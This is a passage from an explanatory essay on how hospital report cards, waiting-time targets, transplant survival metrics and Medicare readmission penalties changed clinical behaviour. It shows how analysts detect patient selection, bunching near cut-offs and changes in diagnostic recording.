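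Some of the refusals seem to have been harmless because they moved difficult cases to the hospitals best equipped for them, which is one aim of report cards. At teaching hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania, bypass patients remained about as ill as before. At other hospitals, bypass patients' previous medical spending, a sign of how ill they were, fell by more than a tenth. Teaching hospitals also received sicker heart-attack patients.

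But patients also received different treatment. Surgeons operated on more of the healthier heart-attack patients, meaning those with no hospital stay in the previous year. About 15 per cent of this group normally had bypass surgery within a year, and the report cards raised that by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. Among sicker patients, who made up 29 per cent of the total, the bypass rate barely changed. But fewer of them had angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the blocked artery with a balloon passed through a blood vessel. Their angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points from 8.8 per cent. Both groups also waited longer for treatment.

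The healthier patients gained little from the extra surgery. Their rate of return to hospital with heart failure fell by about 0.2 percentage points. Among the sicker patients, that rate rose by a little over 2 points, compared with an average rate of about 9 per cent for all heart-attack patients. The sicker patients' rate of second heart attacks also rose by about half a point. One version of the analysis found that their death rate within a year rose by 0.8 points, while another found a smaller increase that could easily be due to chance. Hospital spending on the average heart-attack patient rose by about 4 per cent.

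Dranove and colleagues then applied the same method to the bypass patients alone, as earlier studies had done. Among these patients, the one-year death rate fell by about 1 percentage point after the report cards. Among all heart-attack patients, it rose by about 0.45 points, an estimate at the edge of statistical significance. The report cards seem to have saved lives only when the analysis leaves out heart-attack patients who did not have surgery.

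The estimated harm to sicker patients is surprisingly large, however. For every 100 of them, fewer than two missed an angioplasty, yet about two more were readmitted with heart failure. Even if every missed angioplasty had led to a readmission, that would not quite account for the rise. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and a general wariness of invasive treatment caused the rest. Their comparison with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey alone gives more believable proportions, with about three fewer procedures and 1.5 more readmissions for heart failure per 100 sicker patients. In that comparison, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant.

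The study has other limitations. Only two states had these report cards, so another change in heart care in either state could be mistaken for their effect. Dranove and colleagues allowed for existing trends, but not for every such change. Heart-attack patients were also only about a quarter of older people having bypass surgery, so the heart-attack figures would not show whether surgeons became better at treating the rest. The data end in 1994, too soon for bad surgeons to have left and good ones to have raised their standards.

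### The case for the report cards

Hannan and colleagues found that New York's raw death rate after bypass surgery fell by 21 per cent between 1989 and 1992, from 3.52 to 2.78 per cent. The risk-adjusted rate fell by 41 per cent, from 4.17 to 2.45 per cent.

The adjusted rate fell by 41 per cent and the raw rate by only 21 per cent, so the predicted risk of the average patient must have risen by about a third in three years. On paper, New York's surgeons were taking on sicker patients, the opposite of what the critics feared. Dranove's spending figures suggest that the patients were healthier. Fuller recording of illness by surgeons could explain the conflict, and the check on how hospitals record their results covers that possibility. If the patients were no sicker, the improvement was closer to 21 per cent than to 41.

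Peterson and colleagues provide better support. The AHRQ, the federal health care research agency, reports their finding that older New Yorkers became significantly more likely to have bypass surgery after the programme began. Between 1987 and 1992, their death rate within 30 days of the operation fell by 33 per cent, compared with 19 per cent nationally. That left it about 17 per cent lower than if it had followed the national trend. But these rates did not account for how ill patients were. Dranove and colleagues also found a rise in the number of operations, which can happen even while surgeons turn down the sickest patients, if they operate on more of the healthier ones.

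Massachusetts helps test whether publishing results reduced deaths, because it had no statewide reporting. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) found that the state's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery still fell by 42 per cent between 1990 and 1994. New York, which did publish results, achieved the same reduction in three years, so its improvement may have been a little faster. But bypass surgery was becoming safer across the country, and a state that had just begun to publish its figures could easily take credit for the trend.

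New Jersey's experience is more encouraging. Hannan's later study, *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (2003), compared Medicare patients in several regions from 1994 to 1999. Risk-adjusted mortality fell significantly in New Jersey and changed little elsewhere. New Jersey was also the only region to start a programme in those years. One state is limited evidence, but the timing is consistent with the programme having reduced mortality.

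Publication plausibly helped by prompting hospitals to improve their heart-surgery programmes. Chassin (2002) describes many New York hospitals doing this in response to the data. In an earlier interview, *'Managed competition'* (1997), he credited peer pressure and the health department's work with hospitals, rather than patients shopping around. *Journey to top performance* (2015) describes a later example at Long Island Jewish Medical Center, where managers noticed in 2006 that deaths after heart-valve surgery were well above the state average and began a review of the whole programme to find out why.

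Studies disagree about how patients responded to the ratings. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found that hospitals and surgeons with good results did not gain a larger share of patients. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, which used data from 1991 to 1999, found that hospitals flagged as poor performers lost relatively healthy patients to competitors and then improved. Some of that improvement may have happened only because a run of bad luck ended.

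Surgeons with the highest death rates were also much more likely than others to retire or stop practising after each report. That should make surgery safer if the report cards correctly identified the worst surgeons. Arnold Epstein, who co-wrote the study of the ratings' accuracy, warned in the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* that the consequences could be very unfortunate if the report cards were wrong.

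The same study found that New York's ratings helped predict which hospitals' later patients would survive, so the rankings are unlikely to have been mostly noise. But patient selection could produce the same result. If Hospital B refuses frail patients every year, its low death rate this year will correctly predict a low death rate next year, even if its surgeons are no better than Hospital A's.

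### Angioplasty and the patients in shock

Several states later also published results for angioplasty (percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI). Many angioplasty patients are having a heart attack, so a refusal can harm them within hours.

Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, compared nearly 50,000 Medicare heart-attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania with about 48,000 in seven nearby states that did not publish results. Like Dranove's team, they counted everyone admitted with a heart attack. In 2010, 37.7 per cent had angioplasty in the reporting states and 42.7 per cent in the others. Among patients in cardiac arrest or cardiogenic shock (when the heart is too weak to supply the body with blood), the figures were 41.5 and 46.7 per cent. Yet overall mortality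 did not differ between the two groups of states.

Massachusetts introduced reporting during the study, which allowed a comparison over time. The raw percentages suggest something less dramatic than the conclusion often drawn from this comparison, that doctors began to turn patients away.

| Share of patients who had angioplasty | Before reporting began in Massachusetts | After |
|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks, Massachusetts | 40.6% | 41.1% |
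| All heart attacks, non-reporting states | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Shock or cardiac arrest, Massachusetts | 44.2% | 43.9% |
| Shock or cardiac arrest, non-reporting states | 36.6% | 44.8% |

Doctors in Massachusetts treated about the same share of patients before and after reporting began. In the non-reporting states the share rose, and for patients in shock it caught up with Massachusetts, which had been well ahead. Reporting may have stopped the share in Massachusetts from rising further. But doctors there may also have already been treating nearly everyone in shock who could benefit, which would have left little room for a rise.

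The equal death rates could also mean that some patients would not have benefited from the procedure, so avoiding it did them no harm. Mauro Moscucci, a cardiologist at the University of Miami, raised this possibility in an editorial quoted in *Public reporting reduces PCI rates in AMI patients*. New York's health department had made a similar argument about an earlier survey by a researcher named Narins. According to HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*, William Van Slyke, a deputy commissioner, said the 79 per cent of doctors who reported avoiding procedures had more likely avoided ones that were too dangerous for the patient.

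Harm to a few patients could also be too small to show in overall mortality. The gap in 2010 was 5 procedures per 100 patients. If each missing procedure would have cut a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, mortality would be only 0.5 points higher in the reporting states. Other differences between states could easily hide that. Joynt's results therefore make it unlikely that reporting caused many deaths, but they don't show that every refusal was harmless.

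Some authorities responded by leaving the most serious cases out of the published figures. If the 20 high-risk patients in the opening example were excluded, hospitals A and B would both publish a death rate of 1 per cent, and treating those patients would no longer raise A's rate. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors became less averse to risk where the published death rates left out heart-attack patients in cardiogenic shock, but that other high-risk groups may still go without treatment.

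When a state excludes patients in shock from its table, readers can't see how well Hospital A treats its sickest patients, or that Hospital B doesn't treat them at all. The state should therefore keep counting patients in shock separately.

The wider evidence on public reporting is still mixed. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, note that systematic reviews mostly find a benefit, possibly including fewer deaths, but the underlying studies disagree widely. Leivaditis and colleagues (August 2026) judge that outcomes have improved modestly and that risk aversion is the most consistently documented side effect. They did not formally grade the studies for bias, and their evidence for improvement includes New York's 41 per cent fall, which Massachusetts matched without a report card.

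### How to count the refused

The remedy is to begin with the illness instead of the operation:

1. List everyone admitted with the illness, and assign each patient to the hospital that admitted them first. A hospital then can't improve its figures by sending a dying patient elsewhere, as Nightingale worried.
2. Sort the patients by how ill they were before treatment, using records that nobody wrote for the ranking, such as earlier hospital stays.
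3. Compare the share treated in each group with the share in earlier years and in places that publish nothing. The total number of operations isn't enough, because it can rise while the sickest patients lose out.
4. Count deaths and readmissions over a fixed period, such as a year, whether or not the patients had the procedure.

The third step would show that Hospital B treats none of its high-risk patients, and the fourth would give 5.8 deaths instead of 0.8.

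Governments can also publish report cards on this basis. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness in the early 1990s, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that doctors there avoided sick patients. Readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states without surgical report cards. However, the California and Wisconsin report cards were based on less detailed records and may have had little influence on doctors.

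South Korea published information on the care of heart-attack patients in general. *Public Reporting on the Quality of Care in Patients with Acute Myocardial Infarction* followed 83,378 of them from 2007 to 2012. More patients had their blocked arteries reopened in time, the opposite of what one would expect if hospitals were avoiding difficult cases. Mortality did not change among patients with the type of heart attack that most urgently needs this treatment, but fell among the others. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of these changes came from the reporting.

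Counting deaths among everyone with an illness, not just those who had surgery, makes it harder to identify good surgeons. Within a year of having a heart attack in 1994, 16 per cent of older American patients had bypass surgery and about 33 per cent died. If a hospital operating at that rate halved its surgical death rate from 4 to 2 per cent, its overall heart-attack mortality would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points. Someone who already has a surgeon willing to operate can reasonably look at surgical results, but a health department deciding whether a hospital serves its patients well needs the results for everyone with the illness.

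A list of refused patients is also harder to draw up for planned operations. A person with a narrowed artery and occasional chest pain may never enter a hospital, and if their cardiologist expects surgeons to refuse and doesn't ask, there is no refusal to record. The closest substitute would be cardiologists' records of whom they considered for surgery, whom they referred and what happened next.

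## Look at what happens near cut-offs and deadlines

When surgeons turn patients away, those cases are left out of the score. A pass mark or a time limit divides the remaining cases into successes and failures, so staff can improve the score only by moving a case from failure to success.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours for extra lessons, the pass mark is 60, and each hour of individual help raises a pupil's score by 2 points. Ten pupils who score 58 would all pass with an hour each, while one pupil who scores 40 would need all ten hours. In a class of 30, helping the ten raises the pass rate by about 33 percentage points, and helping the one raises it by about 3. If the school were judged on its average score, the teacher would have no such reason to favour the ten, because an hour spent on any pupil would add 2 points to the class total.

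Deadlines have the same effect. Under a four-hour limit, a hospital has a reason to hurry a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes, even one with a sprained wrist. Once the four hours have passed, the hospital has missed the target for that patient, and further delay does not make its score any worse.

### How to look for a pile-up

1. Find out exactly where the line is, which side brings the reward, and when the clock starts and stops.
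2. Get the individual times or scores and count the cases in narrow bands on both sides. Averages and pass rates hide the pattern.
3. Estimate how many cases each band would hold without the rule. The trend further from the line gives a rough idea, and years or places without the rule give a better one.
4. Compare the extra cases on the rewarded side with the gaps elsewhere, to see where they came from.
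5. Find out what happened to those people, and to people whom the rule doesn't cover.

In this invented example, a hospital has to get patients out of its emergency department within four hours:

| Time in the department | Patients expected without a limit | Patients with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3h 20m to 3h 40m | 84 | 84 |
| 3h 40m to 4h | 76 | 126 |
| 4h to 4h 20m | 68 | 30 |
| 4h 20m to 4h 40m | 60 | 48 |

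Fifty more patients than expected leave in the last twenty minutes before the limit, and fifty fewer leave in the forty minutes after it. Staff probably got those patients out sooner or recorded an earlier time. If the missing patients were instead those who used to leave after two or three hours, the limit would have kept them in the hospital longer. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, warn that a target gives anyone already beating it a reason to let their performance fall towards it.

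Some peaks are harmless. If nurses round times to the nearest half hour, any hospital's records will have peaks at three and a half and four and a half hours as well as at four.

Counting cases works less well for pass marks, because a teacher can't get a pupil to score exactly 60. Plotting pupils' gains against their earlier scores is usually more informative.

### Chicago's pupils in the middle

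In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) looked at Chicago pupils' gains in this way, first after the city's 1996 reforms and again after the No Child Left Behind Act. They compared pupils who took a test after its results began to carry consequences with pupils of similar earlier attainment who had taken the same test before. Pupils with unluckily low scores tend to improve the next year in both groups, so the comparison largely removes that effect.

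After each reform, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. We would expect this if teachers were concentrating on pupils who might pass.

The required standard varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers' attention moved with it. That would not happen if teachers simply pitched their lessons at the middle of the class, whatever the pass mark.

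Jacob's finding that scores rose most in Chicago's weakest schools is consistent with this, because a weak school can raise its scores a lot by concentrating on its better pupils while its weakest learn no more than before. A parent whose child is far behind would learn more from how pupils with similar earlier scores got on, since the pass rate can rise even if those pupils do no better than before.

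### Four hours in an English emergency department

In the early 2000s, the government gave English hospitals star ratings based on targets, and managers whose hospitals did badly risked losing their jobs. One target limited the time patients spent in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. According to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, from 2004 hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the required share to 95 per cent.

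Bevan and Hood cite the National Audit Office, which found that the share of patients spending more than four hours in A&E fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in April to June 2004, even though more people were using the departments. But they also cite Locker and Mason, who found a peak in departures at the four-hour limit.

That peak was much less dramatic than one in ambulance response times. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and at some of them the recorded times had a sharp spike at eight minutes. A crew can hardly time its arrival that precisely, so the spike suggests that somebody changed the records. A peak in A&E departures is weaker evidence of false times, because a doctor can decide to admit a patient after three hours and fifty-five minutes.

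Hospitals also found ways to meet the A&E limit without improving the department. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals commonly drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when performance was measured. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This may have delayed help for other seriously ill people, because the ambulances could not leave.

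Patients reported longer waits than hospitals did. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients had spent less than four hours in A&E, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had. Some may have misremembered, or counted time that the hospital did not. But the survey figure was up from 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients' accounts also showed an improvement.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the peak to estimate how the limit affected patients. Their method, known as bunching, compares the actual pattern around a cut-off with an estimate of the pattern without it, much as in the table above. They found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Deaths fell by 14 per cent. If 30 in every 1,000 of these patients would otherwise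 have died, that would mean about four fewer deaths.

The peak and the fall in deaths are compatible. The peak shows that the limit changed what doctors did, but not whether this helped or harmed patients. Someone who would have left after four and a half hours, and now leaves after three hours and fifty-five minutes, adds to the peak but gets to a ward 35 minutes sooner. Some of the extra admissions were probably unnecessary, but for most people an unnecessary night in hospital is less dangerous than a delay in treating a serious illness.

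Gruber and colleagues think the shorter waits saved lives, though the extra admissions might have done so instead. When they compared groups of patients, deaths had fallen most in the groups whose waits fell most, not in those whose admissions rose most. In a column for VoxEU, they acknowledge that this comparison doesn't establish cause.

Later evidence also suggests that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England between 2016 and 2018, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. Hospitals with long waits may also give worse care in other ways, so waiting may not have caused all of those deaths. Governments in Australia introduced similar four-hour rules, and Open Forum reports that a study of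 16 hospitals there found less overcrowding but could not determine whether fewer patients died.

The 14 per cent also covers only people who came to emergency departments, so it leaves out patients with cancelled operations and anyone still waiting at home for an ambulance. Patients whom a target doesn't cover can suffer badly. One large English hospital met its waiting limit for first eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no waiting limit. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary committee's report that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and they think the true number was probably higher.

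The four-hour standard is still 95 per cent, but English hospitals as a whole have not met it since 2015. The health service has worked towards lower interim goals, such as 78 per cent by March 2026. A lower goal is more realistic, but it gives hospitals more freedom to choose which patients miss the limit. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients have minor problems and 30 need a bed. A hospital can reach 78 per cent by dealing with all 70 on time and only eight of the 30. The other 22, who are among the sickest, could wait five hours or twelve without changing the figure. Anyone comparing hospitals by this standard should also look at the number of very long waits and at the results for admitted patients separately.

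### One year after a transplant

For years, the best-known measure of American transplant programmes was the share of patients alive, or of transplanted organs still working, one year after the operation. Because of this deadline, a death lowered the figure if it came on day 364 but not if it came on day 366. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) publishes results for every programme each January and July, and the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, uses such results to choose programmes for review.

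ProPublica reported in 2019 on a patient at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey who suffered brain damage and never woke up after a heart transplant in 2018. In recordings of staff meetings, the director of the transplant programme urged colleagues to keep him alive because of the programme's survival figures. The recordings are unusually direct evidence of the director's motive, but they concern only one hospital.

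If many hospitals did this, deaths should dip just before the anniversary and rise just after it. In *Mortality around the One-Year Survival Metric after Liver Transplantation*, Blebea, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019) looked for that pattern among 67,245 adults who had liver transplants between 2005 and 2017, adjusting the daily death rate for patients' characteristics.

| Days after the transplant | Change in the daily death rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
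|---|---|---|
| 361 to 365, compared with the two weeks before | +23% | −14% to +74% |
| 366 to 379 | +25% | −1% to +59% |
| 366 to 395 | +5% | −12% to +25% |

There was no sign of a dip in the last five days. The rise in the following two weeks fell just short of statistical significance, and it nearly disappeared over 30 days. Blebea and colleagues conclude that hospitals are probably not prolonging life support to meet the one-year standard.

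That seems right as a description of ordinary practice, but the 30-day result adds less support than it appears to. If deaths rose by 25 per cent for 14 days and then returned to normal, the average rise over 30 days would be about 12 per cent, which is well within the interval. The estimate for programmes at risk of review, where the motive is strongest, was also very imprecise, with a range from 66 per cent fewer deaths to 56 per cent more. A few cases like the one in Newark could not visibly raise the death rate among tens of thousands of patients.

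A programme can protect its survival rate much more easily by avoiding risky patients and organs, as some heart surgeons did. According to the American Society of Transplantation's *Appropriate One-Year Outcomes for Measuring Success in Organ Transplantation* (2017), average one-year survival already exceeded 90 per cent, and regulators were identifying many centres as underperforming because of differences of less than 2 percentage points. The society said centres had become more risk-averse, even though a transplant roughly doubles a kidney-failure patient's life expectancy compared with dialysis. As in heart surgery, an operation that helps a very ill patient can still count against the centre if the risk adjustment doesn't fully account for how ill the patient was.

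The American Society of Nephrology (2026), which represents kidney specialists, described the same pressure in a March 2026 letter to the government. It said some programmes may at times be cautious about accepting organs to stay in good standing with the OPTN. Both societies represent people whom the regulators judge, so they have an interest in looser standards. Their claim is plausible, but figures for the organs that centres refused and the patients who died waiting would make it more convincing.

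Centres can also take patients off the waiting list. This is sometimes right, because a patient can become too ill to benefit from surgery, but a centre worried about its survival rate has a reason to remove patients sooner. The nephrologists' letter cites a 2016 study by Jesse Schold and colleagues on the association between removals from the kidney waiting list and oversight of centres. An association alone would not show why centres removed patients, since those with poor results may also have sicker patients on their lists.

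### Counting refused organs and deaths on the waiting list

The OPTN's reviewers now also look at what happens before the operation. According to SRTR, they use four measures for most organs:

- how many transplanted organs fail within 90 days
- how many of the organs of patients who survive those 90 days fail within a year
- how often the programme accepts organs offered to its patients, which reviewers have used since the summer of 2023
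- how many patients die after joining the waiting list but before a transplant, which they have used since the summer of 2024.

Splitting the first year into two measures gives a hospital less to gain from briefly postponing a death. A death delayed from day 85 to day 95 moves from one measure to the other, but it still counts. But the cut-off at one year remains.

The measure of deaths before transplant does more to protect patients. SRTR keeps counting people after a programme removes them from its list, unless they transfer to another programme or have a transplant. It follows those who recover for up to 60 days. If a programme takes five patients off its list and they die, along with five who are still on it, all ten deaths count, so removing the dying no longer improves the figure. But the measure leaves out patients who never join the list, so a programme that wants to avoid very sick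 patients now has a reason to turn them away before listing them.

Offer acceptance has a similar gap. A refusal counts only if another centre later accepts the organ. If five centres refuse a kidney and a sixth transplants it, each of the five has a refusal on its record, but if the sixth also refuses and the kidney is never used, no refusal is recorded for any of them. So the measure can detect a centre that is more cautious than the others, but not caution that they all share.

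The test for adult programmes is also lenient. Reviewers step in when a programme's acceptance ratio is probably below 0.30. To calculate the ratio, SRTR adds 2 to both the number of offers accepted and the number expected, then divides the first total by the second. A programme that is expected to accept 20 offers but accepts only 5 gets 7/22, or 0.32, and stays above the threshold.

In March 2025, the OPTN loosened the standards for survival after adult transplants. Reviewers used to step in when organs were probably failing at more than 1.75 times the expected rate. The threshold is now 2.25. For a programme with ten expected failures, that raises the trigger from about 18 failures to about 23, ignoring the allowance for chance. The standards for children, offer acceptance and deaths before transplant stayed the same. Programmes now have less reason to fear a difficult case, but a programme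 with poor surgery can also go on longer before anyone investigates.

Medicare added money in July 2025 through a six-year scheme, compulsory for the kidney transplant hospitals it selects. Its main aim is to increase the number of transplants. CMS's *Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the formula for hospitals that score more than 60 out of 100:

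payment = (score − 60) / 40 × $15,000 × number of Medicare kidney transplants

A hospital with 100 such transplants and a score of 80 receives $750,000. It earns $37,500 for each extra point, whether its score rises from 60 to 61 or from 80 to 81. This avoids the problem with a pass mark, because no point earns much more than the others. If Medicare had paid a fixed bonus for reaching 60, hospitals just below that score would have had far more to gain from one extra point than all other hospitals.

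The 2026 rule, which took effect on 1 July, adds risk adjustment to the measure of how long transplanted kidneys last. The scheme had none in its first year, which gave hospitals a reason to prefer healthier patients and better organs. Hospitals must also tell Medicare patients within ten days if a change in their waiting-list status means they can't receive organ offers, explain why, and say how they could become active again. Each hospital must keep its published criteria for joining the list up to date, so outsiders can at least see whom it says it will accept.

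It is too early to know how the 2025 and 2026 changes have affected patients. The payment scheme finished its first year only in June 2026, and the nephrologists still described programmes as cautious a year after the OPTN loosened its survival standards. American transplants have increased recently, but the society credits much of the increase to the organisations that collect organs from donors.

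A useful test would compare programmes whose organs had been failing at 1.75 to 2.25 times the expected rate with programmes well below 1.75. The change in March 2025 freed the first group from review and made little difference to the second. If fear of review had been leading programmes to turn down organs, the first group should since have begun to accept more of those it was offered. Researchers would also need to follow everyone doctors referred for a transplant, including those who never reached the waiting list, to see whether fewer of them died.

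## Check how the results were recorded

The checks so far mostly rely on the records being accurate. But staff can change what they record without changing the care or the teaching, as some English ambulance services apparently did to meet their eight-minute target.

Fuller recording, generous recording and falsification can all move a score by the same amount, so the totals don't show which of them happened.

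| What changed | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller recording | A surgeon starts listing lung disease, which earlier forms left out | Recalculate the later results using only what the earlier forms would have included |
| Generous recording | A doctor writes "lung disease" for a patient with a smoker's cough | Compare the recorded illness with evidence that earns no reward, such as laboratory results |
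| Falsification | A clerk enters lung disease for a patient with healthy lungs, or a teacher changes a pupil's answers | Reread the medical record, examine the answer sheet or test the pupil again |

Falsification can also change whose scores are counted. Nichols and Berliner (2005), in *The Inevitable Corruption of Indicators and Educators Through High-Stakes Testing*, describe a Texas administrator who gave weak pupils false identity numbers so that their scores would be left out of the district's average. Wrong results can be honest mistakes, too. Nichols and Berliner report that one testing company wrongly marked 440,000 tests in California, more than a tenth of those taken in the state that year.

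### More illnesses on paper in New York

Risk adjustment gives hospitals a reason to record every illness a patient has. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 bypass operations a year and 30 of the patients die. The state's model estimates a patient's risk of dying at 6 per cent if their form mentions lung disease and 2 per cent if it doesn't. The state's average death rate is 3 per cent.

| | First year | Second year |
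|---|---|---|
| Patients with lung disease on the form | 100 | 250 |
| Expected deaths | 6 + 18 = 24 | 15 + 15 = 30 |
| Actual deaths | 30 | 30 |
| Adjusted death rate | 30/24 × 3% = 3.75% | 30/30 × 3% = 3% |

The adjusted rate falls by a fifth, although the same number of patients die and patients are no healthier. If 250 patients had lung disease in both years, the second rate is fair and the first made the hospital look more dangerous than it was. If only 100 had it, the second rate makes the hospital look safer than it was.

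This example keeps the model's risks fixed. If the state recalculates them every year and all hospitals add diagnoses at the same pace, each diagnosis counts for less and the average stays the same. But a hospital that adds more diagnoses than the others still rises in the ranking.

New York's results resemble the example. Between 1989 and 1992, its adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell about twice as much as the raw rate, because patients were recorded as sicker. Green and Wintfeld reported in 1995 that the illnesses recorded for the state's heart patients had risen sharply after the report cards began. A real change in patients is unlikely to explain the rise, because the evidence on patient selection under the same report cards suggests that surgeons were accepting fewer very sick patients.

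Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996) defended the programme's data. The health department compared each hospital's list of patients with a statewide database to make sure nobody was missing. Independent auditors also checked a sample of the forms against medical records. The expected death rate calculated from the audited data did not differ significantly from the rate based on the hospitals' submissions.

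That is good evidence against widespread falsification but weaker evidence against generous recording, because an auditor will accept "lung disease" on the form if a doctor has written it in the medical record. The audits also missed the years when the state first published death rates for hospitals and Newsday first published them for surgeons, since the first audit was in 1989 and annual audits began only in 1992.

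The 1989 audit also makes the innocent explanation harder to support. If the forms already matched the medical records that year, surgeons can't have been leaving many known illnesses off them. Doctors may instead have started writing more in the medical records, or the audit's sample may have been too small to reveal a moderate difference. Outside doctors could test this by reviewing records from before and after publication, in random order and without seeing the dates.

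Hospitals have good reason to encourage fuller records. *Risk-Adjusted Mortality* describes how a hospital can work out which additional diagnoses go with a higher risk category. It notes that hospitals already teach doctors to record the illnesses that raise payments, and suggests that recording those that raise the risk of death may be equally important for revenue and reputation. Such training can make records more accurate, but doctors also learn from it which borderline diagnoses are worth recording.

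*Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* gives an example of the test for generous recording. Medicare pays hospitals more for patients in more severe categories. The study used a separate score for patients' other conditions to check whether they had become sicker between 2012 and 2016, as the categories implied. That score fell in six of 20 groups of diagnoses, stayed the same in ten and rose in only four. The check is imperfect, and a blood test would be better, because the score also depends on recorded diagnoses.

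Definitions can change too. *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries* points out that doctors changed the threshold for diagnosing chronic kidney disease. After such a change, a patient whose kidneys work as before may gain a diagnosis even if the doctor is no more lenient in applying the criteria.

### Medicare's penalties for readmissions

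*The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Ody and Cutler, 2019) reports that about one in five Medicare admissions leads to another within 30 days. Hospitals used to earn money from these readmissions. In March 2010 the Affordable Care Act set up a programme to penalise hospitals with more readmissions than expected. The penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty started at 1 per cent of a hospital's basic Medicare payments and reached 3 per cent in the 2015 fiscal year.

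Risk-adjusted readmissions fell, mostly between the passing of the law and the first penalties. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) traces much of that fall to a change in the electronic claim form. The old form had room for nine or ten diagnoses. From January 2011 Medicare encouraged hospitals to use a new one with room for 25. The share of admissions listing nine or ten diagnoses fell from 81 per cent in November 2010 to 15 per cent in January 2011, when 70 per cent listed eleven or more.

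Ody told the New York Times (2019) that it was "a stretch" to believe that even one hospital had worked out how to prevent readmissions in a month.

To measure the effect of the new form, Ody and colleagues calculated every patient's risk twice, once with all the diagnoses and once with only the first nine on each claim. The two sets of adjusted rates were practically identical until December 2010 and then diverged. The yearly fall in readmissions was 1.04 percentage points greater after the law than before it when all the diagnoses were used, but 0.54 points greater when only the first nine were. The longer form therefore accounted for 48 per cent of the apparent improvement.

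Two details suggest that hospitals were recording diagnoses more completely rather than exaggerating them. First, the programme's risk score relies mainly on diagnoses from the year before the admission, so to raise the score a hospital would have had to exaggerate patients' illnesses before it knew who would come in with heart failure. Second, the share of admissions with eight or fewer diagnoses hardly changed in January 2011. If hospitals had been trying to find more illnesses, the short lists should have grown as well as the full ones.

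Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues had earlier attributed an even larger share of the fall to coding, 63 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*. But they based this estimate on the rise in patients' risk scores, and could not tell how much of that rise came from patients being sicker.

A change that affects nearly every hospital at once distorts the national trend more than the ranking. The change in forms could still have affected some penalties, because a few hospitals switched in 2010 and others waited until January 2012. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 2015 penalties depended on readmissions from July 2010 to June 2013. A hospital that switched late could have looked worse for part of that time because its records made its patients seem healthier.

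After the correction, readmissions still ended up 1.35 percentage points lower over 30 months than the earlier trend predicted. Earlier studies had credited the penalties because readmissions fell more for the penalised conditions than for others, and more at penalised hospitals than at exempt ones. But the penalised groups started with higher rates. A fall from 20 to 18 per cent is twice as many points as a fall from 10 to 9, though both are falls of one tenth. When Ody and colleagues compared proportional changes, they found no significant difference between the groups.

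They accept two explanations for this. The penalties may have had no effect, or they may have led hospitals to improve care for everybody, in which case the benefit was about half as large as earlier estimates. The improvement at exempt hospitals fits the first explanation better, unless those hospitals copied the others. However, exempt hospitals had far fewer patients, so that comparison is imprecise.

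Hospitals could also have relabelled some returning patients. A patient under observation may spend a night in a hospital bed, but the hospital bills the stay as outpatient care and it doesn't count as a readmission. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients used to be readmitted and 20 came back for observation. If those figures become 180 and 35, readmissions have fallen by 20 but total returns have fallen by only 5. Zuckerman and colleagues found that observation stays became more common, but they found no significant association within hospitals between changes in observation stays and changes in readmissions. Relabelling therefore probably explains little of the fall. When judging a single hospital, it is still safer to count observation stays and emergency visits along with readmissions.

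### Did more patients die?

If a hospital reduces readmissions by turning away people who need a bed, some of them may die at home. Wadhera and colleagues reported in 2018 that deaths within 30 days of discharge had risen among patients with heart failure or pneumonia after Medicare announced the programme.

In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, Khera and colleagues (2018) agree that these deaths rose but doubt that the penalties were responsible. Among all patients in traditional Medicare, deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007 for heart failure and since 2006 for pneumonia. Khera and colleagues found that the rise did not speed up when Medicare announced the penalties or began charging them.

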